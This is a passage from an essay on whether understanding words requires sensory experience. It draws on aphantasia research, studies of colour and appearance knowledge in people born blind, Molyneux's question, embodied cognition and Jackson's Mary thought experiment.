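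Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) using a picture of an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick. He asks whether the picture would look the same if the man were sliding downhill in that position. A picture of a sleeping tabby could likewise stand for cats, for tabbies or for sleep. Adding an arrow helps only a viewer who knows how to read arrows. Elsewhere he considers the order to imagine a red patch. Nobody supposes that you must imagine a red patch before you can understand the order.

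The red patch example is a good argument that people can understand at least some words without using an image as a guide. The examples of the old man and the triangle show only that someone must interpret an image, and perhaps understanding "cat" requires both having an image and interpreting it. Testing this requires people who form no mental images.

### Aphantasia

Francis Galton found people who seemed to form no mental images in 1880, when he asked people to think of that morning's breakfast table and describe how bright, sharp and coloured the image was. Several replied that they had always taken talk of a "mind's eye" as a figure of speech. He concluded that scientific men had "feeble powers of visual representation", a phrase quoted in *Living and learning with a blind mind’s eye*. Galton was right that people's mental imagery differs, but he was probably wrong about scientists,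 since William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins repeated the survey with modern scientists and found very few with weak imagery.

In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues coined the term aphantasia for the absence of voluntary imagery. Monzel and colleagues estimate that 3 to 5 per cent of people have aphantasia, although most of these people have faint images and only about 0.7 per cent of the population has none at all. Nine in ten people with aphantasia also report weak or absent imagery for other senses. Most cannot remember ever having had images, but some lost them after an injury or an operation. Many say they see things in dreams.

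Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire. It asks people to imagine sixteen details of scenes, such as a friend's face or a rising sun, and to rate the vividness of each image from 1 to 5. The lowest rating means there is no image and you only "know" that you are thinking of the object. Total scores run from 16 to 80, and researchers use different cutoffs for aphantasia. Someone who scores 30 counts as having aphantasia in some of the experiments described here but not in others.

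A questionnaire also can't rule out that these people have the same inner pictures as everyone else but describe them differently. Binocular rivalry offers a more objective test. When one eye is shown green lines and the other red, most people see mainly one pattern at a time. They are more likely to see the red lines if they have just spent six seconds imagining them. The priming score is the share of trials in which people see the pattern they imagined, so 50 per cent means imagining it had no effect.

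In 2018, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson reported in *The blind mind* that fifteen people with aphantasia showed almost no priming. They later found the same in more than fifty people with aphantasia, in *Revisiting the blind mind*. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* reported results from 30 people. Those with ordinary imagery scored 61.3 per cent, and those with aphantasia scored 52.6 per cent, which was not reliably different from chance.

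That is a fairly small gap between groups. Bouyer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Objective priming from pre-imagining inputs before binocular rivalry presentations*, found that a person's priming score does not predict how vivid they say their images are. Monzel, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Why indecisive trials matter*, pooled the earlier studies and found a modest correlation of 0.29 between the two. In their own data, from 38 people with aphantasia and 73 without, the usual score accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in vividness ratings. This rose to 9 per cent when they gave half credit for trials in which people saw a mixture of the patterns.

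The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the correlation seems to depend on including people who have no mental images. But *Neurodiversity in mental simulation* tracked eye movements instead of asking people what they saw, and found that priming people with a concept altered their perception regardless of how vivid their imagery was, while having them imagine the pattern did not.

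### Drawing, rotating and knowing words

Drawing from memory shows most clearly what people with aphantasia lose. In *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing*, Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues (2020) tested 61 people with aphantasia and 52 with ordinary imagery. Participants viewed photographs of three rooms for ten seconds each, drew the rooms from memory, and later copied them with the photographs in view. Nearly 2,800 online scorers who did not know the study's purpose judged the drawings.

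People with aphantasia drew about five objects per room from memory, compared with a little over six for people without it. The aphantasic group also used less colour, but placed the objects just as accurately. The University of Westminster's *Individuals who cannot generate visual images show difficulties drawing details from memory* reports three invented objects in their drawings and 14 in the other group's. Both groups copied equally well, so drawing skill does not explain the difference. Both also recognised the original photographs almost perfectly, though that test was easy.

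Some people with aphantasia relied on words. One student in *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* saw a container briefly and then described it as blue and cylindrical, with a handle, a white lid and ridges. The student was surprised by the ridges on seeing the container again, because the student had remembered the word but not what they looked like.

If Shepard and Metzler's participants were turning a mental picture, the task should be much harder for people who form no images. In *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) gave people block shapes to compare and a human figure that could face any direction. People with aphantasia took longer but made fewer mistakes. Their response times rose steadily with the angle, just as other people's did, although they more often reported reasoning about the shapes than turning them.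 The steady rise is therefore poor evidence that people rotate a mental image, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument from it.

One man who lost his imagery in later life does show a different pattern. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes MX, who suddenly became unable to picture his wife's face. He solved rotation problems as accurately as ten men of similar age and occupation, but his response time hardly changed between 40 and 160 degrees. He said he was comparing the angles between the objects. People can apparently reach the same answers in more than one way, and only some of those ways produce Shepard and Metzler's pattern.

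None of these tasks tests whether people understand a word. Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025) came closer in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*. They showed 30 Dutch speakers with aphantasia and 29 without it the name of a thing, then a second word, and asked whether the second word named a physical part of that thing. For "bull, horns", the answer is yes.

For some participants, all the wrong pairs were unrelated, like "apple, cloud", so they could succeed by saying yes to any two words that go together. Others saw related wrong pairs, like "donkey, mule", and had to use what they knew about donkeys. Correct "yes" answers took 819 milliseconds on average in the easy version and 956 in the hard one. In both versions, people with aphantasia were about as fast and as accurate as the others. With about fifteen people from each group in each version, the experiment could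 have missed a small difference, but not a general failure to know what things such as bulls are like.

In *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia*, Suggate, Milton and Tree asked people to make comparisons that few have ever memorised, such as whether a train is louder than a car. The 48 people with aphantasia were generally slower but more accurate than the 95 without it. After allowing for the trade-off between speed and accuracy, the team found that the aphantasia group did better on questions about touch. Education may have helped, since about 40 per cent of that group had a postgraduate degree, compared with 18 per cent of the others. In an earlier experiment that the team describes, people with aphantasia judged as accurately as others whether a beaver or a fox has the longer shape. They took longer, but they were also slower when they could see the animals,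 so a lack of images may not explain the delay.

Mental images seem to affect how strongly words move people. Frightening stories make most readers sweat slightly more, which researchers can measure on the skin. This response is weaker in people with aphantasia, although frightening photographs affect them as much as anyone else. They also report being less absorbed in stories. A reader can evidently follow a story about a shark without the mental image that makes other readers nervous.

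### Unconscious images and stored visual knowledge

In *Unconscious mental imagery*, the philosopher Bence Nanay argues that the brain can form an image without any experience of it. People with aphantasia might therefore still understand "cat" with the help of images they do not know they have. Some results from Speed and her colleagues fit this idea. Ratings from other people, including whether a part such as the horns appeared in their first image of an animal, helped predict how quickly people with aphantasia answered in the hard version of the test. But these ratings accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in response times, and Speed and her colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might reflect some kind of unmeasured knowledge about words.

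Brain imaging has produced evidence both for and against unconscious images in people with aphantasia. UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) reports that their primary visual cortex becomes active when they try to imagine something, and interprets this as an unconscious image. Activity alone is weak evidence for that. Monzel and colleagues describe stricter conditions proposed by other researchers. The activity should be in the right sensory system and should differ between an apple and a banana, and the pattern for an imagined apple should resemble the pattern for a seen one. That resemblance was missing in people with aphantasia in the UNSW experiment, which is the main objection in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*.

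Giulia Cabbai and colleagues played evocative sounds, such as a flock of seagulls, to people with aphantasia. The researchers could tell which sound was playing from activity in the primary visual cortex when participants simply listened, but not when they tried to picture what they heard. So hearing seagulls may well produce visual activity in someone who forms no mental images, but nobody has shown that this activity helps them understand anything.

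The rivalry results also count against Nanay's reply. If unconscious images can affect the priming score, as Monzel and colleagues think, people who have them should show some priming, but people with aphantasia show little or none on average. The evidence does not exclude unconscious images in some people with aphantasia, who may not all be alike. The title of The Brains Blog's post *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia* also includes the words "we still don't know", which is a fair verdict.

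Phillips, in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, offers a simpler explanation for part of this, which is that many people with aphantasia cannot imagine colours and surfaces but can still imagine where things are. This would explain why their drawings place objects accurately but use less colour, and why they succeed at mental rotation. It would also explain the rivalry results, since the rivalry test uses coloured patterns. It does not obviously explain how they know that a train is louder than a car.

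Visual knowledge need not take the form of an image, and brain scans suggest that ordinary readers draw on a good deal of it. Anderson, Bruni and colleagues, in *Reading visually embodied meaning from the brain*, analysed scans of eleven people who had read nouns, including "cat", and thought about the properties of each thing without being asked to picture it. They used 17,765 photographs to work out which of the things look alike, and a large body of text to work out which words occur in similar contexts. Brain activity matched the similarities in the photographs better in regions that process the appearance of objects, and those in the text better elsewhere. They did not test whether the visual activity contributes to understanding or merely accompanies it.

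Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*, made a similar comparison in 39 people with and without aphantasia. Participants saw two pictures, held one in mind, and then judged whether a third matched it exactly. Both groups did this equally well. The researchers compared participants' brain activity with CLIP, an AI model with one part for images and another for text. The image part represents a crab and a sailboat as fairly similar, more so than the text part does.

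Several brain regions were organised like CLIP's text part in both people with aphantasia and people with ordinary imagery. One region on the left side was organised like the later stages of CLIP's image part only in people with ordinary imagery, and the groups differed most clearly while looking at the pictures. People with aphantasia may therefore organise what they know about objects less by appearance. This conclusion is tentative, partly because CLIP learned from captions paired with pictures, so its text part may also contain visual information.

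People with aphantasia have some knowledge of what cats look like, whatever its format. Most have normal eyesight and have seen many cats. They can draw the usual conclusions from the word "cat" and tell a cat from a fox, so neither inferential nor referential competence requires conscious mental images. But both may still depend on having seen cats and on what the brain retained from seeing them. Barsalou's theory that concepts reuse perception is compatible with this, since, as Speed and colleagues point out, he wrote in 1999 that there is "no a priori reason" for perceptual knowledge to be conscious. To test whether understanding "cat" requires visual knowledge, researchers need to study people who have never seen anything.

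## People born blind who use colour words

Locke describes a studious blind man who had long puzzled over visible objects, with help from books and friends, and one day boasted that he now understood what scarlet was. When a friend asked him to explain, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke used the story to argue that nobody can define a word for a simple idea. Someone who has seen colours but never a rainbow could learn the word "rainbow" from a description, because it mentions only a shape and a series of colours they already know. They couldn't learn "scarlet" this way, because scarlet has no such parts to describe. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes a similar example of Locke's, in which a blind person learns to call marigolds yellow but supposes that yellow is a texture.

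David Hume turned this into a general principle in 1739. He held that every simple idea is a copy of an earlier impression, meaning a direct experience of sensing or feeling. People can think of a golden mountain without having met one because they have come across gold and mountains separately. But Hume concluded that a person who lacks a sense must also lack the ideas that come through it, so a blind man can form no notion of colours. He allowed one exception, for someone who had seen every shade of blue except one. If that person saw the other shades laid out in order, they would notice the gap and could imagine the missing shade. Hume thought this case too unusual to threaten the principle, but it suggests that knowing how colours are related can sometimes make up for not having seen one of them.

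According to Bedny (2019), Hobbes and Berkeley also concluded that blind and sighted people must have very different concepts, and early educational psychologists dismissed blind people's words for visible things as "verbalisms". The philosophers relied on thought experiments, but researchers can ask blind people what they know.

In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli. At four, she knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can detect them only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. When someone told her to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. Kelli understood "look" to mean exploring with her hands when it applied to her, but she knew that other people did something with their eyes that she could not do.

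### A map drawn from colour names

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, tested whether people born blind know how colours are related. The participants were 16 students who had been blind from birth or early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15, and 16 who could see. Every participant ranked 36 cards, each naming two of nine colours, from the most similar pair to the least. Marmor told them to count two colours as similar if they blend into each other.

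A statistical method called multidimensional scaling turns such a ranking into a map. It gives each colour a point and moves the points until the distances between them match the judged similarities as well as possible. If someone judges orange to be equally close to red and yellow, and red and yellow to be twice as far from each other, three points on a straight line fit these judgements exactly. The same person might then put green next to yellow, blue next to green and violet next to blue. A longer line can fit these colours too, with red and violet at opposite ends. But if the person also thinks violet and red are fairly similar, the line has to bend until its ends nearly meet, and the map becomes a circle.

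All three groups produced a circle, with the colours in roughly the order of the spectrum. The students born blind differed only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. So people who had never seen a colour knew, as a group, that orange lies between red and yellow and that green is far from red.

Marmor concluded that the knowledge of the students born blind was "almost as precise as that of the sighted", which overstates how well the group did as a whole. The map accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted students' judgements, 72 per cent for those who had lost their sight later, and only 44 per cent for those born blind. Within that last group, the map fitted one student's judgements about as well as it fitted the best sighted student's, but accounted for just 8 per cent of the variation in another's. Some of this spread may have little to do with colour, since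 ranking 36 pairs is hard, and in every group the map tended to fit the judgements of students with higher verbal intelligence scores better.

In a 1992 paper, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper reported a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. Their six participants born blind separated warm colours from cool ones but showed almost no trace of a colour circle. All the blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with people who were colour-blind. The two findings are not hard to reconcile, because one study had six people and the other sixteen, and individuals differed widely.

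When Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants judged actual colours, their map collapsed along the line from red to green, as one would expect, but when they judged only the names, they produced the normal circle. They apparently knew more about how red and green are related than they could see, and presumably learned it from other people.

English contains much information of this kind. Marmor points out that people call a green "bluish" but not a yellow, because green lies between yellow and blue. A dictionary she quotes describes yellow as "somewhat less red than orange". Her blind students mentioned conversations about rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress to please sighted people. Five of them said they had used the rainbow or a colour wheel to rank the cards, but as a group these five did not produce a better circle than the others did.

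In Marconi's terms, these students had some inferential competence with colour words but no referential competence. Marmor made the same distinction and expected that, even if the students gained sight, they could not point to red things. The test also did not show that they knew what red looks like.

The man who compared scarlet to a trumpet may also deserve more credit than Locke gave him, because he had learned something about scarlet's place among the colours without learning what it looks like. A trumpet is loud and bright-sounding, and people use scarlet for things they want others to notice. Sighted people often make such comparisons between the senses. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from early in life also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

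### Animals nobody has described

A colour circle contains only nine words, and a person could work out most of it from a few remarks. Knowing what things look like takes far more information, so Kim, Elli and Bedny tested what 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education knew about the appearance of animals. They also used answers from 35 sighted people online for comparison. Few of the blind participants were likely to have touched an elephant or a rhinoceros.

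In the main task, participants sorted cards naming thirty animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. The researchers recorded how often each group put each pair of animals together and correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean the groups ranked the pairs identically, and a correlation of 0 would mean their rankings were unrelated.

| What participants sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How far sighted people agreed on words for their piles (0 to 1) |
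|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The last column gives the chance that two words picked at random from the sighted participants' descriptions were the same. They described their colour piles briefly and in nearly the same words as one another, such as "black and white" for the panda, zebra, skunk and killer whale. Their descriptions of shape were long and vague, and often fitted several piles.

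Blind participants did best on shape and worst on colour, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people told them. Every blind participant's colour sorting was distinguishable from the sighted group's. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer most of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer a good deal about how an ostrich looks without hearing one described.

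The blind participants' mistakes are the best evidence for this. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30 per cent said the same of elephants, which is what one would guess about a mammal. Nine in ten correctly said that pigeons have feathers. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, whereas most sighted people said skin.

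The researchers consider other explanations for the poor results on colour. People may talk about animals' colours less than one would expect, given how easy colours are to describe. Locke would have said that "round" reminds a blind listener of things they have felt, whereas "white" reminds them only of other words. Kim and her colleagues admit that they cannot fully rule this out. Some of the differences were not about appearance. The blind participants rated the animals as less familiar and sorted them differently by diet, which people do not usually learn by looking at an animal's surface.

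Animals may also be an unusually hard case. Most blind participants in an earlier study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that they did not use colour when they sorted these foods into groups. They could say that bananas are yellow, yet this fact seems to have played little part in how they thought about bananas.

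### Why a stop sign is red

Memorising colours is a rather narrow test of understanding them. In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues instead studied what people know about *why* things have their colours. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes three experiments with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people.

Only half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups thought that two bananas would probably be the same colour. They expected the same of two stop signs, because the colour serves a purpose, and thought it less likely of two books. A person who gets the colour of a banana wrong can therefore still know that bananas have a typical colour and that books do not.

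In the most informative experiment, participants imagined landing on a remote island with objects nobody had ever seen, including green gems used for power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals around the home. They heard the colour of one object and judged how likely another of the same kind was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave very similar answers, and both groups again expected colour to be more consistent for natural things and for things whose colour serves a purpose. No one could have memorised the answers, so participants must have worked them out from general beliefs about how things get their colours.

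The two groups also gave similar explanations. About a third of each said that natural things just are the colour they are, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects whose colour has a function, half of each group appealed to convention and a quarter to visibility. Blind people had more trouble with isolated facts about colour than with explanations, which suggests nearly the reverse of a common view going back to Locke. On that view, Bedny told the National Eye Institute (2021), a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

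Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this work in 2025 in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of sixty manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. Having many colours helps the first object in each pair do its job, but makes no difference to the second or hinders it.

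Blind and sighted participants both gave the first kind of object more colours, by a similar margin. Individual participants' estimates correlated with those of a separate sighted group at an average of 0.59 for blind participants and 0.72 for sighted participants. When asked about the fairy tale book, one sighted participant said the ones at home were colourful. A blind participant said such books were for children, and that colours catch a child's attention.

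Blind participants may simply have heard people call fairy tale books colourful. A text-only language model produced broadly similar estimates, so text contains the information in some form. But learning this way would mean remembering a great many remarks, one for each object, whereas someone who knows what a designer is trying to achieve can make a reasonable guess about an object they have never heard of. Hauptman and colleagues do not claim that inference replaces being told. Most blind people know that school buses are yellow, which they could hardly have learned without being told.

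The beliefs people use in these inferences also come partly from language. A blind person may learn from others that shops use bright packaging to attract customers, and combine that with what they know about customers. Much of what they know about appearance was therefore never stated to them, but they could not have inferred it without the things they were told.

### Two ways of storing the colour of a rose

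Sighted people can learn that roses are red by looking at roses or by hearing about them. In 2020 Xiaoying Wang and colleagues tested whether the brain represents knowledge from these two sources differently, by comparing sighted people with people blind from birth or very early life. They looked for brain regions where patterns of activity reflected what people knew about the colours of objects.

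Wang and colleagues found that some brain regions, including areas that respond to seen colour, carried knowledge of object colour only in sighted people. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe carried it in both sighted people and people born blind. They concluded that the brain has at least two codes for object colour, one derived from the senses and another from language and reasoning. Sighted people have both, and people born blind have only the second. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an earlier imaging study that found something similar for the colours themselves. In sighted people, visual cortex reflected how similar the colours are, while in blind people, regions related to language did.

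This fits the behavioural results well. If sight were the only way to acquire a code for colour, blind people should have nothing in the brain that distinguishes red things from green things. If both sources led to exactly the same code, the visual regions should look alike in blind and sighted people.

The second code holds more than abstract words. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* compared concepts of things in the world that blind people cannot perceive, such as "rainbow", with abstract concepts such as "freedom". An area in the same part of the temporal lobe processed both kinds, but the researchers could still distinguish them within it.

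The code that comes from sight may also depend on language more than it first appears to. According to the full title of *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, this knowledge "requires a connection with the language system". But Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found knowledge of objects' colours in monkeys, which have no developed language system. A brain can apparently link objects with their colours without language, whatever language contributes in humans.

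We can also learn less about understanding from brain imaging than we might hope, because two people can evidently use the same brain region for birds and still disagree about whether a crow is like a dove. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people's similarity judgments differed more for birds and mammals than for places, but that the blind participants' brains still had the usual specialised network for living things.

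### A cube by touch and then by sight

Blind people can perceive shape directly by touch, but not colour. In 1688 the Irish politician William Molyneux wrote to Locke about a man born blind who has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. He asked whether the man, if he gained his sight, could tell which was which by looking, before he touched them.

Molyneux's question is whether a concept acquired through one sense can be applied immediately through another. Locke and Berkeley answered no. Berkeley thought that the shapes we see and the shapes we feel have nothing in common, and that people learn to connect them by experience. Leibniz thought a man born blind who gained sight might be able to tell a cube from a sphere by reasoning, since only the cube has corners.

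In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues reported the best-known attempt to answer the question. They tested five people in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth with treatable conditions, mostly cataracts. Before surgery, none could make out shapes. Within 48 hours of the operation on the first eye, each took a matching test with pairs of large toy blocks, in which they saw or felt one block and then had to pick it out from two.

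The children were right 98 per cent of the time when they felt both the sample and the choices, and 92 per cent when they saw both. When they felt the sample and had to find it by sight, they scored 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers later retested three of them with new blocks, having given them no special training. One had improved after five days. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reports that the children matched touch to sight about 80 per cent of the time at the retest.

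Held and colleagues concluded that the answer was "likely negative". Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objected that the children may not yet have been seeing solid shapes. A child could match two views of the same block by its outline or general look, but matching a seen block to a felt one requires seeing it as three-dimensional. Other newly sighted people, tested weeks or months after surgery, had mistaken the faces of a cube in a shaded picture for separate objects. If the children in Held's study saw blocks this way, they did not see a solid shape that they could compare with the one they had felt.

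This is a serious objection, and the 92 per cent score does not resolve it. Schwenkler suggested using flat shapes or showing the blocks on a turntable, since movement seems to help newly sighted people see solid shape. Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, replied that with easier shapes a child might count corners, as Leibniz imagined, and reach the right answer by reasoning without recognising anything.

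Even a perfect test of newly sighted people might reveal little about everyone else. *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* points out that years of blindness may change how a person represents shape, by touch as well as by sight. It concludes that newly sighted people cannot show how sight and touch are connected in people who have always had both.

The improvement is easier to interpret than the first failure. The children already had the concept of a cube, and they began to recognise cubes by eye within days. The neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone, quoted by Discover, said they were "not starting from zero". Colour may take much longer. One patient, MM, had surgery at 12 after early blindness, and after six months of trying she still could not reliably tell a red light from a green one. She had to learn to see colours before she could start matching names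 to them.

### What embodied cognition can say in reply

Theories of embodied cognition, the modern successors to Locke and Hume, hold that people think with the same systems they use to perceive and act. One is Barsalou's theory that concepts reuse perception. In another, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller argues that the brain links a word's sound to its meaning because the two keep occurring together. A child hears "kick" while kicking, so the cells for the word and the cells for the movement become a single network.

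A good deal of evidence supports this theory. In an experiment by Pulvermüller and colleagues, reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated parts of the motor system at or near those that move the tongue, fingers and feet. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* cites studies in which words for colour or motion activated the matching visual areas, and others in which such words affected how people responded to real colours or movements. The theory also explains how a word comes to be about anything outside language, which a network of labels cannot explain.

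The same paper acknowledges that most of this evidence is correlational. Activity in the motor system might be necessary for understanding "kick", might help without being necessary, or might be a side effect. People born blind are useful here because they cannot re-create the sight of scarlet. If understanding "scarlet" at all required re-creating that sight, they should not know that scarlet is closer to orange than to green, or that a manufacturer might choose it to make something easy to see.

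Defenders of the theory would make it true by definition if they answered that blind people have only a set of true sentences about a colour, not the concept of it. That answer also does not fit how blind people reason about stop signs or objects on an imaginary island. Burge's argument counts against it too. If his patient can have thoughts about arthritis while partly misunderstanding it, a blind person who knows a great deal about scarlet can surely think about scarlet.

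A better reply is that embodied theories don't require everyone to use the same senses. Barsalou's account allows concepts to vary with the thinker's body, and there are signs that they do. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, early-blind and sighted people rated how strongly they associated words with each of six senses. As its title suggests, touch seems to play part of the role that vision plays for sighted people. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people asked to convey a concept without speaking gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for things too large to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up, such as a banana. On this view, a blind person's concept of a cat is fully embodied, since it draws on fur, weight, warmth and purring.

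Colour is harder for the defender to explain, because no other sense detects it. Pulvermüller answers that a word can get its grounding from other words. Someone who has learned "fire", "blood" and "warm" through experience can learn "red" from sentences that connect it with them. This is plausible, and would explain why blind people place red nearer to hot than to cold. But accepting it means accepting that a person can acquire much of a concept through language, provided that some of their other words are grounded in the senses.

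People born blind differ from sighted people in more than their lack of sight. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that their occipital lobe, which processes vision in sighted people, responds to language, and that they may understand difficult sentences better than sighted people do. Part of what they know about colour may depend on a brain that has reorganised around other sources of information.

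The embodied theorist therefore has good reason not to conclude that language alone was enough. Every blind person in these experiments had hands, ears and a human brain, and had grown up among people who cared how things looked. When Kelli learned that milk was white and her dog was golden, she already knew the taste of milk and the feel of the dog.

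## A colour scientist who has never seen colour

Some of the students born blind in Marmor's study knew the colour circle well and others hardly knew it at all, so it is hard to tell whether they lacked something words cannot convey or had just not heard enough words. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist who has heard everything about colour but has never seen it.

In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) imagines Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and lectures on a black-and-white television. She knows everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal facts that follow from them. She knows which wavelengths reach people's eyes from the sky, what the light does in their brains, and how their lungs and throats then produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson thinks that when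 she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she obviously learns what it is like to see red.

The idea predates the Mary thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes C. D. Broad, who in 1925 imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could see the structure of atoms. Broad said the archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the nerves of a human nose but could not know how it smells, unless he smelled it or somebody told him. The last exception is odd, because Mary is supposed to be unable to learn what red looks like from being told about it.

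### Jackson's argument and the limits of lectures

Jackson used Mary to attack physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. His argument, which philosophers call the knowledge argument, has three steps:

1. While she is in the room, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. She does not know every fact about them, because she learns something about them when she first sees colour.
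3. So some facts about other people are not physical.

The second step concerns other people because nobody disputes that Mary's own experiences change. Before her release, there were no facts about her experience of red for her to miss. But other people had been seeing red all along, and Jackson thinks she will realise how poor her idea of their mental lives had been. He also denies that she could have corrected it earlier by reasoning better.

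In a survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 82 per cent of respondents agreed that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. This is good evidence that the intuition is common but weaker evidence that it is right, since none of the respondents had met anyone who knew all the physical facts.

The third step is harder to defend, because people can learn something even if they weren't missing any facts. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice. He may know that John is in Amsterdam but have forgotten that he is John. When he finds out where he is, he learns something, although he already knew where John was. If Mary's case is like his, she can learn what red looks like even if physicalism is true.

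What sentences could not give Mary is a separate question from whether physicalism is true. The philosopher Paul Churchland imagined a lecturer who believes that experiences have non-physical qualities and explains them to Mary on her television. Churchland argued that she would still learn something from seeing the tomato, so Jackson's argument would refute the lecturer's view as well as physicalism. Jackson replied that the lectures could teach her that the quality people call yellow differs from the one they call blue nearly as much as white differs from black, but could not teach her everything about either quality.

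This may adequately defend the attack on physicalism. But if it is right, lectures on any other subject would have left Mary with the same gap, so she is not ignorant because she was taught only physics. Some philosophers now read the argument this way. Robert Howell, for instance, concludes that objective information, which a thinker can grasp without having had any particular experience, is not enough for a complete understanding of the world. On his reading, everything in the world may still be physical.

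### What Mary gains from the tomato

Jackson originally thought that Mary learns new facts when she first sees colour. She could already use the word "red" in conversation, and could explain better than anyone why other people use it. But she did not know a fact about what happens when they see red things, so she understood the word incompletely.

Jackson later gave up this view. He had believed that the non-physical qualities of experience have no effects on anything. By 1995 he thought that, if so, we could not know about them, because an experience of red that had no effects could not cause Mary to believe she was having it. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson writes that the redness of our reds "can be deduced in principle" from enough information about the physical world, although it seems otherwise. If so, Mary could have worked out every fact about red in her room.

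David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains abilities. Lewis's example was Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. No lesson in chemistry or physiology will teach you what it tastes like, but Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, denies that tasting it gives you information the lessons omitted. He argues that it gives you the abilities to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict your own behaviour by imagining it, such as whether you would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988) adds the ability to remember the taste.

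Lewis illustrates this with a machine that combines two devices, like a clock radio. One is a data bank that stores the information it is given, reasons with it and answers questions. The other recognises a pattern only after it has been exposed to it and made a template from it. Lewis sees no reason why the machine should also be able to make a template from a description in its data bank. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability, or at most lacks the information in a usable form. He suggests that people might be rather like this.

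On Lewis's account, Mary knows every fact about red before her release and lacks only some skills. This explains how a listener could know all the facts and still be unable to recognise red on sight. On this account, the limit also depends on how the listener is built. A machine that turned descriptions into templates for recognising colours would be possible, so Lewis gives no reason to think that every listener must share Mary's difficulty.

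Jackson replied by supposing that Mary had once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she knows what other people experience, but then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from a single case. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so Jackson argues that her worry must be about whether she has learned a fact.

Other critics dispute the link between knowing what an experience is like and being able to imagine it. Earl Conee and Torin Alter describe someone who cannot imagine colours at all but is staring at something green. Surely this person knows at that moment what it is like to see green. The example fits many people with aphantasia, though it may have sounded far-fetched when they published it in the 1990s. Lewis could appeal instead to the ability to remember or recognise the colour. But Raymont (1999), in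 *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, defends Jackson against appeals to any of these abilities, partly because people learn what an experience is like the first time they have it, before they have a memory of one.

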